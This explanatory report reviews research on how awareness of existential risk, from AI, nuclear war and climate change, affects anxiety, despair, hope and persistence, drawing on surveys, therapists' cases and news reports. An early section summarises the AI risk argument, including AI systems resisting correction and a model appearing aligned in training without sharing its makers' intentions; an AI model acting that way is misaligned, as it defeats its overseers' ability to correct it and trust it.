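# How awareness of existential risk affects anxiety, motivation and persistence

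## What do existential risk, anxiety, despair and hope mean in this research?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made candidate; engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are newer. Some people believe that such a catastrophe may happen within their lifetimes, and a smaller number work to prevent it. Psychologists have studied the effects of such beliefs mainly in connection with climate change and nuclear weapons. Research on people who fear AI is recent and limited, so conclusions about them often rest on comparisons with people who fear climate change or nuclear war. These comparisons require care because researchers use "anxiety" and "hope" to mean quite different things.

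### Existential risk and p(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a decade of Nazi-style rule, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential even with billions of people alive under it. According to *Existential Risk*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, "humanity" does not mean the biological species, so a future in which people have changed beyond recognition is not automatically a catastrophe. Philosophers still argue over the details. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs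 definitions based on lost potential against definitions based on lost expected value, though the distinction probably matters little to people who are anxious about existential risk.

The argument that AI poses such a risk (AI risk, for short) goes roughly like this. Developers may build systems that plan and act far better than people before anyone knows how to make them pursue the intended goals. Staying switched on and gathering resources helps a system reach almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction and compete with people, and a capable enough one would win. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces versions of this reasoning in the arguments of 12 speakers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who adds that a model that understands its own situation might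 learn to do well in training without sharing its makers' intentions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without an AI taking over. Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Of the 111 AI experts whom Field surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only about one in ten invited experts took part, so these shares are rough.

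People in the field often sum up their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Two people who both say 20% may have in mind different events (everyone dead, or everyone alive but powerless) over different periods. p(doom) is also a poor guide to how people feel, since one person may live cheerfully with an estimate of 50% while another loses sleep over 2%.

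### Six kinds of distress

Surveys often combine several states that have different causes and probably different effects. A person can be in more than one of these states at once.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Repeated thoughts about what might go wrong | An engineer reads about a new AI model and spends the evening going over what people might do with it |
| Anxiety | Tension and apprehension about a possible future harm | The same engineer sleeps badly and feels tense all week, often without any particular thought in mind |
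| Clinical anxiety disorder | Anxiety so lasting and hard to control that it causes serious distress or disrupts a person's life | For months a student cannot stop worrying, misses classes and avoids friends, and a clinician diagnoses a disorder |
| Despair | The conviction that a wanted outcome is out of reach, together with loss of the will to try | A campaigner decides that nothing can prevent a catastrophe and stops answering messages from her group |
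| Burnout | Exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness after prolonged stress at work | After three years of constant deadlines, a policy analyst feels drained and no longer cares how his reports turn out |
| Grief | Sorrow over a loss, including a loss that a person expects | A couple mourn the grandchildren they no longer expect to have |

Someone in any of these states could truthfully answer yes to "Are you distressed about the future of AI?", so a researcher with only that answer would not know what to predict. An anxious person still regards the outcome as open, while a person in despair does not and may feel quite calm. Burnout is especially easy to misattribute to AI risk because it also occurs in unrelated jobs, such as nursing and tax accounting. A safety researcher's burnout is weak evidence that fear of extinction wears people down, since long hours might have caused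 it.

A high score on an anxiety questionnaire is not a diagnosis. Questionnaires typically record how often a person has had certain symptoms recently. A clinician making a diagnosis also considers how long the symptoms have lasted, how badly they interfere with the person's life and whether something else explains them.

The Beck Hopelessness Scale is the closest thing to a standard measure of despair. According to Feldman and Jazaieri's *Feeling hopeful* (2024), its creators defined hopelessness as a system of negative expectations about the future, and their first analysis of people's answers found three components: expectations, loss of motivation, and feelings about the future. These can occur separately. Someone who expects the worst but keeps working is pessimistic without being in despair.

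### Two meanings of hope

To hope for something is, at a minimum, to want it and to believe it possible but not certain. Surveys about hope can mix up the wish and the expectation. Leshem and Halperin (2024), in *Introducing the Bidimensional Model of Hope and its conceptual and methodological utilities*, describe noticing this while studying Israelis and Palestinians. Some earlier researchers had reported high levels of hope for peace and others extremely low ones, apparently because some respondents were reporting how much they wished for peace (very much) and others how far they expected it (not very much). A person can say without contradiction that she really hopes for peace and has no hope of it. Leshem and Halperin therefore propose measuring the wish and the expectation separately. The same advice would suit a survey of AI researchers, most of whom presumably wish very strongly for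 humanity to survive, whatever they expect.

Psychologists disagree about what hope involves beyond that minimum. Many consider it a feeling. In Richard Lazarus's theory, hope arises when a person quickly judges that an outcome is desirable and that there is some chance of it. Everyday usage also leans this way. Feldman and Jazaieri cite a study in which college students described hope as an emotion 56% of the time and as a thought 40% of the time. Their questionnaire for hope as an emotion includes the statement "Even when I experience setbacks, I still feel hopeful."

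C. R. Snyder, the psychologist behind the most widely used hope scales, started from goals instead. *Development and Validation of the State Hope Scale* (1996), by Snyder, Sympson and colleagues, describes hope as a combination of two beliefs about oneself. Agency is the belief that one can start and keep up the effort to reach a goal, and pathways is the belief that one can find routes to it. Feldman and Jazaieri give the example of someone looking for a job. Updating a résumé is part of a pathway, and the thought that "I've gotten a job before, so I know I can do it again" is agency. In Snyder's later theory, progress towards a goal brings good feelings and a blocked route brings bad ones. Over the years these experiences build up into a lasting disposition that affects how the person approaches the next goal. His scales, however, measure the beliefs rather than the feelings.

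The two senses overlap but are not the same. Feldman and Jazaieri found that scores on their emotion scale added information that Snyder's scale did not. Snyder's hope concerns goals that a person pursues, whereas people also hope for things largely beyond their control, such as peace or recovery from a grave illness. *Hope and Hopelessness* points out that Snyder also put less weight than earlier theorists on expecting success. A safety researcher could therefore score high on his scale, with plenty of plans and energy for her own projects, while thinking it unlikely that humanity will survive.

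### Personal, collective and societal efficacy

What Snyder calls agency is close to what other psychologists call efficacy, and some critics argue that it is a form of efficacy and not part of hope. Efficacy beliefs have three levels.

Personal efficacy is the belief that one's own actions can make a difference. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023), a review of research on hope and climate action, gives the example of telling people that a government agency is likely to take comments from ordinary citizens into account. Collective efficacy is the belief that one's group can bring about change by acting together. A protester has it if she thinks officials would ignore her letter but not two thousand letters from her organisation. Societal efficacy is the belief that society as a whole can solve the problem, whoever does the work. Experimenters try to raise it with news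 of recent climate laws or pictures of solar panels, which may encourage people without giving them anything specific to do.

Because these beliefs can change independently, a "hopeful message" may mean several things. One student may be sure that governments will bring AI under control but see no role for himself, while another person may think her own research is useful but doubt that governments will act in time.

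### How to read r and d

Two statistics carry most of the findings in this area. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures move together. At 0, knowing a person's score on one measure is no help in guessing the other (at least along a straight line). At 1 the two rise in perfect step, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. Heights give a feel for the values in between. In the data that Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, uses as an illustration, the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.40. Take two fathers at random: there is a 63% chance that the taller one also has the taller son, where a coin toss would give 50%. (The formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.)

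In their meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Geiger and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 between hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement here means any measured involvement, from talking about the problem to supporting a policy. By the same formula, the more hopeful of two people has about a 56% chance of being the more engaged. The correlation did not differ reliably between hope measured as a feeling (r = 0.18) and hope measured as a way of thinking (r = 0.14).

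The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Usually one group received a treatment, such as a hopeful message, and the other, the control group, did not. Suppose people who read the message score half a point higher than the control group on a 7-point scale of willingness to act. Then d is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 2, because the half point is smaller relative to the ordinary differences between people.

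A d can be turned into a plainer quantity, the chance that a random person from the treated group scores above a random person from the control group:

Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula comes from comparing one randomly chosen person from each group. When scores are rescaled so that each group has a standard deviation of 1, the group averages differ by d. Over many such pairs, the treated person's score minus the control person's score averages d. The variance of this difference is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The treated person scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which has probability Φ(d/√2).

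An effect size, d, can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the treated group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. With no effect, that chance is 50%. It is about 52% at d = 0.08, the average effect of the hope treatments that Geiger and colleagues pooled, and about 64% at d = 0.49. For comparison, the textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* puts the difference in height between young Dutch men and women at about d = 2, which gives a 92% chance that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman. A result of 52% does not mean that the message affected 52% of the people who read it.

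The conversion assumes that scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups. Symptom scores often aren't, since most people outside clinics report few symptoms and a minority report many. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated data of various shapes and found that d itself was little affected, while the percentage could be badly wrong. Some of their simulated groups differed fivefold in spread, which is more than most message experiments are likely to show, but the percentages are still best treated as approximate. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, regards the usual cut-offs of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large as arbitrary. An effect below 0.2 can still matter, as a reliable drop in suicides would at d = 0.1.

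### What each kind of study can show

What either statistic can show depends on the design of the study. In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question people only once, so if the more hopeful respondents also do more, their answers cannot show why. Hope may have led them to act, but acting may equally have given them hope, or a belief in their own efficacy may have produced both.

Experiments can show whether a message causes a change. Experimenters randomly assign people to see a hopeful message, a neutral one or a fear appeal (a message that stresses a threat in order to move people to act), and then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the message. However, most experimenters measure the outcome within minutes, and often the outcome is only a stated intention. Any feeling the message stirs may fade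 within days.

Persistence means engagement that continues over months or years, including after setbacks. To observe it, researchers need longitudinal studies, which return to the same people over time. *Longitudinal study of metacognition's role in self-efficacy and hope development* cites several that found that students with high hope, in Snyder's sense, were more likely to complete their degrees. This is evidence that hope predicts persistence, but hopeful students may also have started with better grades or more money. To show that hope itself causes persistence, researchers would have to raise it in a random half of a group and check on everyone much later.

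Hardly any studies of global threats have followed people over time. All 22 of the purely correlational studies that Geiger and colleagues collected were cross-sectional, and 21 of the 24 experiments measured engagement immediately. Only one of the 46 studies drew on climate activists. A single survey of people already in a movement also misses those who gave up and left. Following people over time helps only if researchers keep track of those who quit, who may well be the least inclined to fill in another questionnaire.

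## How distressed are people who work on AI risk, and is the risk the cause?

Many people who work on AI risk find the work a strain, but few seem to have a clinical disorder. It is much less clear how much of the strain comes from the risk itself. PhD students and postdocs in fields that pose no such risk have similar problems, at rates that are not obviously lower. The direct evidence consists mainly of a small survey, a few therapists' observations of their patients, and a series of news reports from 2026.

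### A survey of about 80 people

Spencer Greenberg runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. In 2026 his team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other problems that they consider important and neglected. He described the results in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers in such causes. Rodriguez, the interviewer, puts the sample at roughly 80. Greenberg gave a range of 60 to 110, depending on the question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically spent less than ten years in their field.

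The team asked whether people had psychological difficulties in their work, how big these were, what kind they were and what had helped. Respondents ticked their difficulties on a list, and the median respondent ticked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, 60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Others were loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties in relationships (28%) and fear of their own or other people's death (22%). Just over half (52%) said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

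Yet very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, though Greenberg gave no exact figure. He concluded that people in these jobs struggle but do not usually become ill.

Ticking a difficulty on a list is weak evidence that it is serious, and Greenberg pointed out that the most common difficulties need not be the worst. When the team asked people to describe their difficulties in their own words, only about 9% mentioned death, compared with the 22% who ticked it on the list. About 13% mentioned loneliness or trouble with relationships, compared with the 32% who ticked loneliness and the 28% who ticked relationships. People given a list report troubles too small to mention unprompted, but without one they can forget real troubles, so the share for whom fear of death is a real burden may lie between 9% and 22%.

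Some of the categories are also broad. The survey combined hopelessness and depression in one option because Greenberg thinks they usually go together. The 29% therefore includes people who felt low but hadn't given up on the future, so it can't be used to measure despair. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as burnout, which Greenberg took to cover anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

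At least one survey question let people report only harm. Respondents rated how hard the work had been on their mental health on a scale starting at zero, and a couple complained that they had no way to say it had helped. One of them had suffered badly from hopelessness until the work largely resolved it. Others reported that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, even something small.

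With 80 respondents, chance alone gives the 54% for anxiety a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, and that assumes a random sample. Greenberg did not explain how his team found its respondents, and a survey about psychological difficulties probably attracts people who have some. Suppose anxious people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. The true rate p would then satisfy

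2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 0.54

which makes p about 37%. If anxious people were three times as likely to answer, the true rate would be about 28%. The bias could also run the other way, since exhausted people may ignore surveys, and anyone who had already quit was probably not there to answer.

A widely read forum post uses Greenberg's figures to show how common mental health problems are among people working on AI safety. In a footnote, the post acknowledges that the survey covered other causes too, and that the AI safety respondents might differ from the rest. The groups may well be similar, but distressed campaigners for farmed animals are probably not distressed about AI, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for each cause. The post also gives an AI model's estimate that the field loses 6–7% of its output to poor mental health, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured that output.

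### What therapists see

Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk, and they described a rough sequence. Some patients feel a high at first, because they have learned something important about the world and can do something that matters. Patients then enter a state of low-level emergency, in which they compulsively check the news and feel they are not allowed to stop. After longer in the field, some repeatedly work intensely and then collapse, and some come to feel that nothing they do will help. Friendships also suffer, sometimes with people who share the same fears. When the stakes seem existential, a disagreement about whether it is acceptable to work at an AI company can turn into an accusation of helping to end the world.

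A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has published six cases, altered so that nobody can recognise the patients. They are worth going through one by one, because they have quite different causes:

- Alex, an engineer at a company that fights ageing, expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) either to destroy humanity or to cure ageing by itself. Either way his job seems pointless to him, so he quits, and he wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth.
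- Bella, who is anxious by temperament, learns that nobody knows how to make such an AI safe or when it will arrive. Her own therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel worse.
- Chang studies the inner workings of AI models. The subject has taken over his life, but he lives far from the cities where his colleagues gather, and his family don't really understand what he does.
- Dmitry, a student, works on AI safety all the time, burns out, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work.
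- Ezra, a recent graduate, applies to one AI safety organisation after another. They all reject him, and he takes a job elsewhere that makes him sad.
- Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk solid but sees respected colleagues dismiss them, and begins to doubt her own judgement.

The therapist considers these patterns highly specific to AI safety. That seems right for Alex and Bella, who are troubled by the prospect of powerful AI. But Dmitry and Ezra's problems could just as easily be those of young musicians. Chang and Francesca have the ordinary problem of caring about something the people around them don't take seriously, as vegetarians and religious converts also do. So the risk directly causes distress in perhaps two of the six cases, although all six people might say their trouble is about AI.

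Therapists learn more about a person's life than a questionnaire can record, so they are good at noticing problems that a survey designer wouldn't think to list. But they can't say how common those problems are, because they see only people who sought help. The six cases were also chosen to illustrate a range, so "two out of six" can't be used to estimate how common a problem is in the field.

### Reports from inside AI organisations

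In September 2026 the Financial Times ran a report headed "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". Several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or seen a counsellor. According to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), a South Korean newspaper's account of the report by 이 (2026), four people with knowledge of the matter attributed this to the intense testing that staff carry out before companies release new models, and to the technology spreading faster than expected while its abilities rose steeply. A tester who works late before a launch, on a model that frightens her, has both problems, and neither she nor a reporter could easily say how much each contributes to her distress.

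"Several" is also hard to interpret. Five people on stress leave could be unremarkable or alarming, depending on how many people work there and how many took such leave in calmer years.

Two months later, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two leading American AI companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if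 that hurt the company.

This is strong evidence of alarm but only indirect evidence of distress. A person can calmly judge a model unsafe, just as an engineer can calmly refuse to sign off on a bridge. Mills did not report whether her sources had trouble sleeping, but they did describe distrusting their employer, which is itself a strain. Nurses and soldiers also suffer when they believe their superiors are making them take part in something wrong.

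Anonymity lets employees speak without risking their jobs, and when more than two dozen people give a reporter a similar account, it is unlikely that one person imagined it. But the reporter can't establish what share of the companies' thousands of employees feel the same way, and alarmed employees are probably more eager to talk to the press than contented ones. Some sources may also have a purpose, such as pressuring executives to delay a model. Readers also can't check a year later whether the same people feel better or have left.

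Accounts from named people are a little easier to check. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). But he did not think the feeling was universal. In his resignation post, reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, whereas those at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon had just quit in protest and was not a neutral observer, which makes the difference he saw between the two companies more telling.

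A person can also know about a danger without feeling it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post by Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests that he had known the argument for some time before it affected him.

Greenberg and Rodriguez recorded their interview in mid-June 2026, so the survey's respondents answered before Coxon resigned and before the autumn breakthroughs that, according to Mills, shocked researchers at both companies. A survey now might well find more anxiety, but nobody has published one that repeats the same questions.

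### The comparison with academia

A commenter on the forum post doubted that AI safety work is unusually hard on people. Early-career academics are also young, ambitious, competitive and prone to working late, so the commenter had a chatbot look up how they were doing. Most of what it found appears below beside Greenberg's results.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
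| Switching off from work | 68% had difficulty | 49% of 6,320 PhD students reported a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% were hopeless or depressed | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
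| Loneliness | 32% were lonely or isolated | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of about 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The chatbot made at least one mistake, attributing the pooled figures for both anxiety and depression to the same nine studies of 15,626 students. Those studies produced only the anxiety figure, while the depression figure comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 12–23% for anxiety and 18–31% for depression. Another of the chatbot's comparisons, which is not in the table, used data from only 62 psychology students at one Canadian university.

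A bigger difficulty is that hardly any row compares like with like. Greenberg's respondents appear to have three times the PhD students' rate of anxiety, but they only ticked a box marked anxiety or worry, while the students had to score above a clinical threshold. If very few of Greenberg's respondents had a clinical disorder, they may have been better off than the students. The last row is probably the fairest comparison, and the postdocs do slightly worse in it, even though Greenberg's question also counted people who had considered only cutting back.

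Another reader replied that academia was a poor comparison. Academics have low pay, too much competition for each post and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely without those burdens, something else must be adding to their distress, most obviously the risk. This is a good argument if the premise is true.

Work in AI safety can be hard to get and is often short-term, whereas a postdoc's contract tends to last for years. One estimate from 2025 put AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time jobs. For 2026, people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships, many of them short or part-time, after which fellows have to apply for something else. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts jobs at a given moment and the second counts places over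 a year. Of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4–7%. In one group of 18 MATS fellows, a third were doing independent research five months after their extended funding ended, and about one in six was unemployed.

The counter-reply rebuts the claim that AI safety workers have it easy. But it applies best to newcomers like Ezra, and less well to permanent staff at a wealthy AI company, the people Mills wrote about. Greenberg's survey can't settle the matter because he did not say how many of his respondents had secure jobs.

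The first reader also noted that people in the field may like to think they suffer because their work is so momentous, since this is more flattering than blaming bad hours and career worries. That is a reason for caution, but a flattering explanation can still be correct. Similar rates of distress also don't prove similar causes. Coal miners and heavy smokers might cough equally often, but that wouldn't show that coal dust is harmless. The comparison mainly shows that rates as high as Greenberg's can occur without existential risk as the cause.

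### Worriers, high stakes and long hours

Perhaps anxious people are more likely to enter the field. Greenberg called himself a lifelong worrier who used to spoil his weekends by thinking about what might go wrong. People like him may take arguments about catastrophe seriously sooner than others do. If so, people who work on AI risk would be more anxious than average even if neither the work nor the risk had harmed them. Bella seems to be an example, since she was anxious before she heard of the problem.

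Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Some people who find the subject unbearable presumably avoid it or leave, which would make those who remain unusually resilient. Researchers could separate selection from the effects of the work by measuring fellowship applicants' anxiety before anyone is accepted, and again a year later in both those accepted and those rejected.

A third reader of the forum post suggested that high stakes cause both the motivation and the strain. People hear that the outcome could be catastrophic and that too few others are working on it, so they change careers and work very hard, but they also become tense. On this account, the most strained people in a survey might also be the most dedicated, even though strain isn't what makes them work. Therapy that relieved their tension would leave their reason for working intact, but persuading them that AI was harmless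 would probably remove both.

Greenberg thinks many high achievers make this mistake about themselves. They drive themselves with guilt and self-criticism, notice that they get a lot done, and become afraid to stop. He accepts that the method often works, but thinks it costs a great deal and may end in burnout. (What might work better is a matter for later in the report.)

If high stakes make people work longer, the risk and the job are partly overlapping causes of distress. Suppose a researcher believes that humanity has five years left, works 70 hours a week for that reason, and burns out. The long hours burned her out, as they might a lawyer, but she would have worked fewer without the belief. One of Greenberg's respondents explained that there is always more good left to do, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Guilt about resting has the same origin. Rodriguez, who recognised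 this guilt in herself, said another motive was wanting other people to admire her for working hard.

The risk can cause distress in at least two ways. It can frighten people directly, as it did Bella, or lead them to live in a way that would exhaust anyone, as it did Dmitry. The most common problems in Greenberg's survey (trouble switching off, imposter syndrome, burnout and guilt) fit the second pattern better, or have nothing to do with the risk. Fear of death, which fits the first most plainly, was the least common problem he gave a figure for.

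Some of his respondents said that their anxiety fell once they began to work on the problem. If working conditions were the whole cause of their anxiety, it should have risen instead. For these respondents, the fear apparently came first and the work relieved it. However, they were relying on memory, and people who felt worse after starting may have left.

### Same stakes, different jobs

Greenberg's team may already have the data to test whether the risk of extinction is the main cause of the distress. The people in the survey who work on animal welfare resemble those who work on AI in age, ambition and belonging to a community where many feel a duty to do as much good as possible, but their work does not centre on human extinction. If they are equally anxious and equally unable to switch off, extinction can't be the main reason, unless the suffering of billions of animals is as upsetting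 as the possible end of humanity. With about 80 people in total, only a large difference between the groups would show up.

Climate scientists are another useful comparison because they study a global threat and many of them have secure jobs. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed the 233 scientists who wrote a major report for the UN's climate panel. Of the 92 who answered, about six in ten said they felt anxiety, grief or other distress because of concerns over climate change. That is close to the 54% of Greenberg's respondents who reported anxiety or worry. Most scientists who write these reports are established researchers, so short contracts and job hunting probably explain little of their distress. This makes it more plausible that a threat can distress the people who study it, whatever their working conditions.

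The comparison is still imperfect. The question named climate change as the cause, and some respondents who agreed might not have mentioned it unprompted. More than half of the authors did not answer. Climate scientists are also watching measurable damage that has already begun, so some of their distress is grief over actual losses. Most people who work on AI risk fear something that has not happened.

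In a University College London survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Researchers who worry most about something else, such as disinformation, may still think extinction possible, and the share may have risen since the survey, which predates the advances of 2026. Even so, the figure is a reason not to assume that stress in the AI industry comes from existential dread. The evidence so far also lacks a comparison group of people who build and test the same kinds of models under the same deadlines but seldom think about extinction. If they sleep just as badly in the week before a launch, the deadline is more likely to be the cause.

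## What does the threat of catastrophe do to people outside the field?

Most people seldom think about human extinction, even if they consider it quite possible. Psychologists found this with nuclear war in the 1980s, and the few relevant polls suggest something similar about AI. Climate change seems to trouble people more, especially the young, but estimates of how many people it actually harms differ more than tenfold.

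### Nuclear war: high odds, little worry

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of adults. The average respondent put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetime at one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. In the 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. From these answers, Fiske estimated that people gave themselves roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

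The typical adult rarely worried about nuclear war. People mentioned fear and terror when an interviewer raised the subject, and 77% supported a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, but most had never signed a petition or written to a politician. Fiske compared the average American to a friend of hers with cancer, who also had a one-in-three chance of dying and went on with her normal life. Some people called this friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

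The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, would have been closer to the second group. He thought Americans suffered from psychic numbing, which he defined as "a diminished capacity or inoculation to feel" (quoted in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*). On this view, people shut off a fear they can't bear, and the effort leaves them with little energy to act. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), which advises peace activists, describes a vicious circle in which people who feel powerless avoid the subject, and people who want to avoid it find it convenient to feel powerless. The article accepts that some numbing is useful. Helen Caldicott, the most famous antinuclear speaker of the time, said she mostly pretended life would go on, and that she sewed for her children and made cakes.

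Lifton's idea of numbing is hard to test, because calm people count as evidence for it just as frightened people do. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), the psychiatrist Robert Coles similarly complained that colleagues who spoke of numbing were treating anyone who wasn't scared as psychologically deficient. The idea is also based on people who have been through something terrible. Lifton (2025) describes veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder in whom numbing alternates with considerable anxiety. It is less clear that someone who has only read about a danger can be numb in the same sense.

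Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, offers a more ordinary explanation. Most people pay little attention to politics of any kind, so it isn't surprising that they paid little attention to the threat of nuclear war. They also doubted that they could do anything to prevent a war, and Fiske pointed out that they may have been right. On her account, a person can understand the danger and still have no particular reason to think about it in daily life.

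In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath, and researchers did dozens of studies of its effects. Afterwards, people thought about nuclear war more and felt more hopeless about it, even if they hadn't watched, apparently because the film received so much coverage. The extra attention faded after several weeks. If most Americans had been holding back terror, the reaction might have been stronger or lasted longer. Fear that rises and falls with the news fits Fiske's explanation better, although the numbness Lifton described may simply have returned.

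People who expected a nuclear war weren't always worried. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that war was likely and that nobody could prevent it, but they expected to survive and reported little worry. Another group in Fiske's review, whom one study called altruistic fatalists, thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent. They reported little anxiety and tried to do some good in the meantime.

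### What was wrong with the studies of children

Children and teenagers reported more fear than adults. The best evidence comes from Jerald Bachman, whose team surveyed between 16,000 and 19,000 American students each year in their last year of high school. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, reports that the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. The share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. Bachman's team asked the same questions every year, so a change of wording can't explain the increase.

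It is harder to say how many children were frightened at any one time, because studies that asked in different ways got very different answers:

| Respondents | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 356 students in Chicago | An open question about problems facing the world | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Over 1,000 students in Toronto | Their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
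| 913 students in California | How much each of 20 possible worries troubled them | 58% were worried about nuclear war |
| 6,851 young people in Finland | Their three main fears for their lives and futures | 81% named war |

Some of the variation may be due to country or year, and a main fear is not necessarily a frequent one. Californian students worried more about their parents dying and about getting bad grades than about nuclear war. The Toronto researchers also asked about frequency, and 8% of their students said they felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. That figure is probably the closest to a measure of distress from this period.

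Beardslee and his colleague John Mack had started the new wave of research with a questionnaire for 1,143 students in three cities. Beardslee acknowledged that they had not chosen the schools systematically or compared the fear with other worries, and that asking only about nuclear matters let students guess what the researchers were interested in. Coles thought questionnaires were the wrong method. He interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and concluded that fear of the bomb occurred mostly in well-off families. Poor Black children in the Boston neighbourhood of Roxbury talked to him about drugs and a future without work.

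Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how he chose the children, and that Bachman's much larger surveys suggested the opposite. Students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of Black students expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white students. Expecting annihilation isn't the same as worrying about it, but the answers about worry showed few class differences. Coles was probably wrong that the fear was particular to rich children, though probably right that a survey can't show what place a fear has in a child's life.

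Critics also objected to the researchers' politics, since several of them openly opposed the arms race. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile account of lessons about nuclear war, cites Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn, who considered most of the studies amateurish and politically motivated. The article is obviously political too, and political motives on either side don't make Bachman's numbers wrong. But it raises a fair worry that the lessons may have caused some of the fear that the studies measured. One teaching guide told teachers to admit their own fears to the class, and a survey of those pupils a week later would have partly measured fear they had picked up from their teachers.

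Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric problems, and that no large study had tried to find out. In California, the most worried students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, the students who said they had no fear felt the most helpless. However, Fiske cites a study that linked nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of support from other people. Perhaps the worried teenagers in California and Toronto were mostly those who took an interest in the world, while a smaller number of people were already troubled and focused their distress on the bomb.

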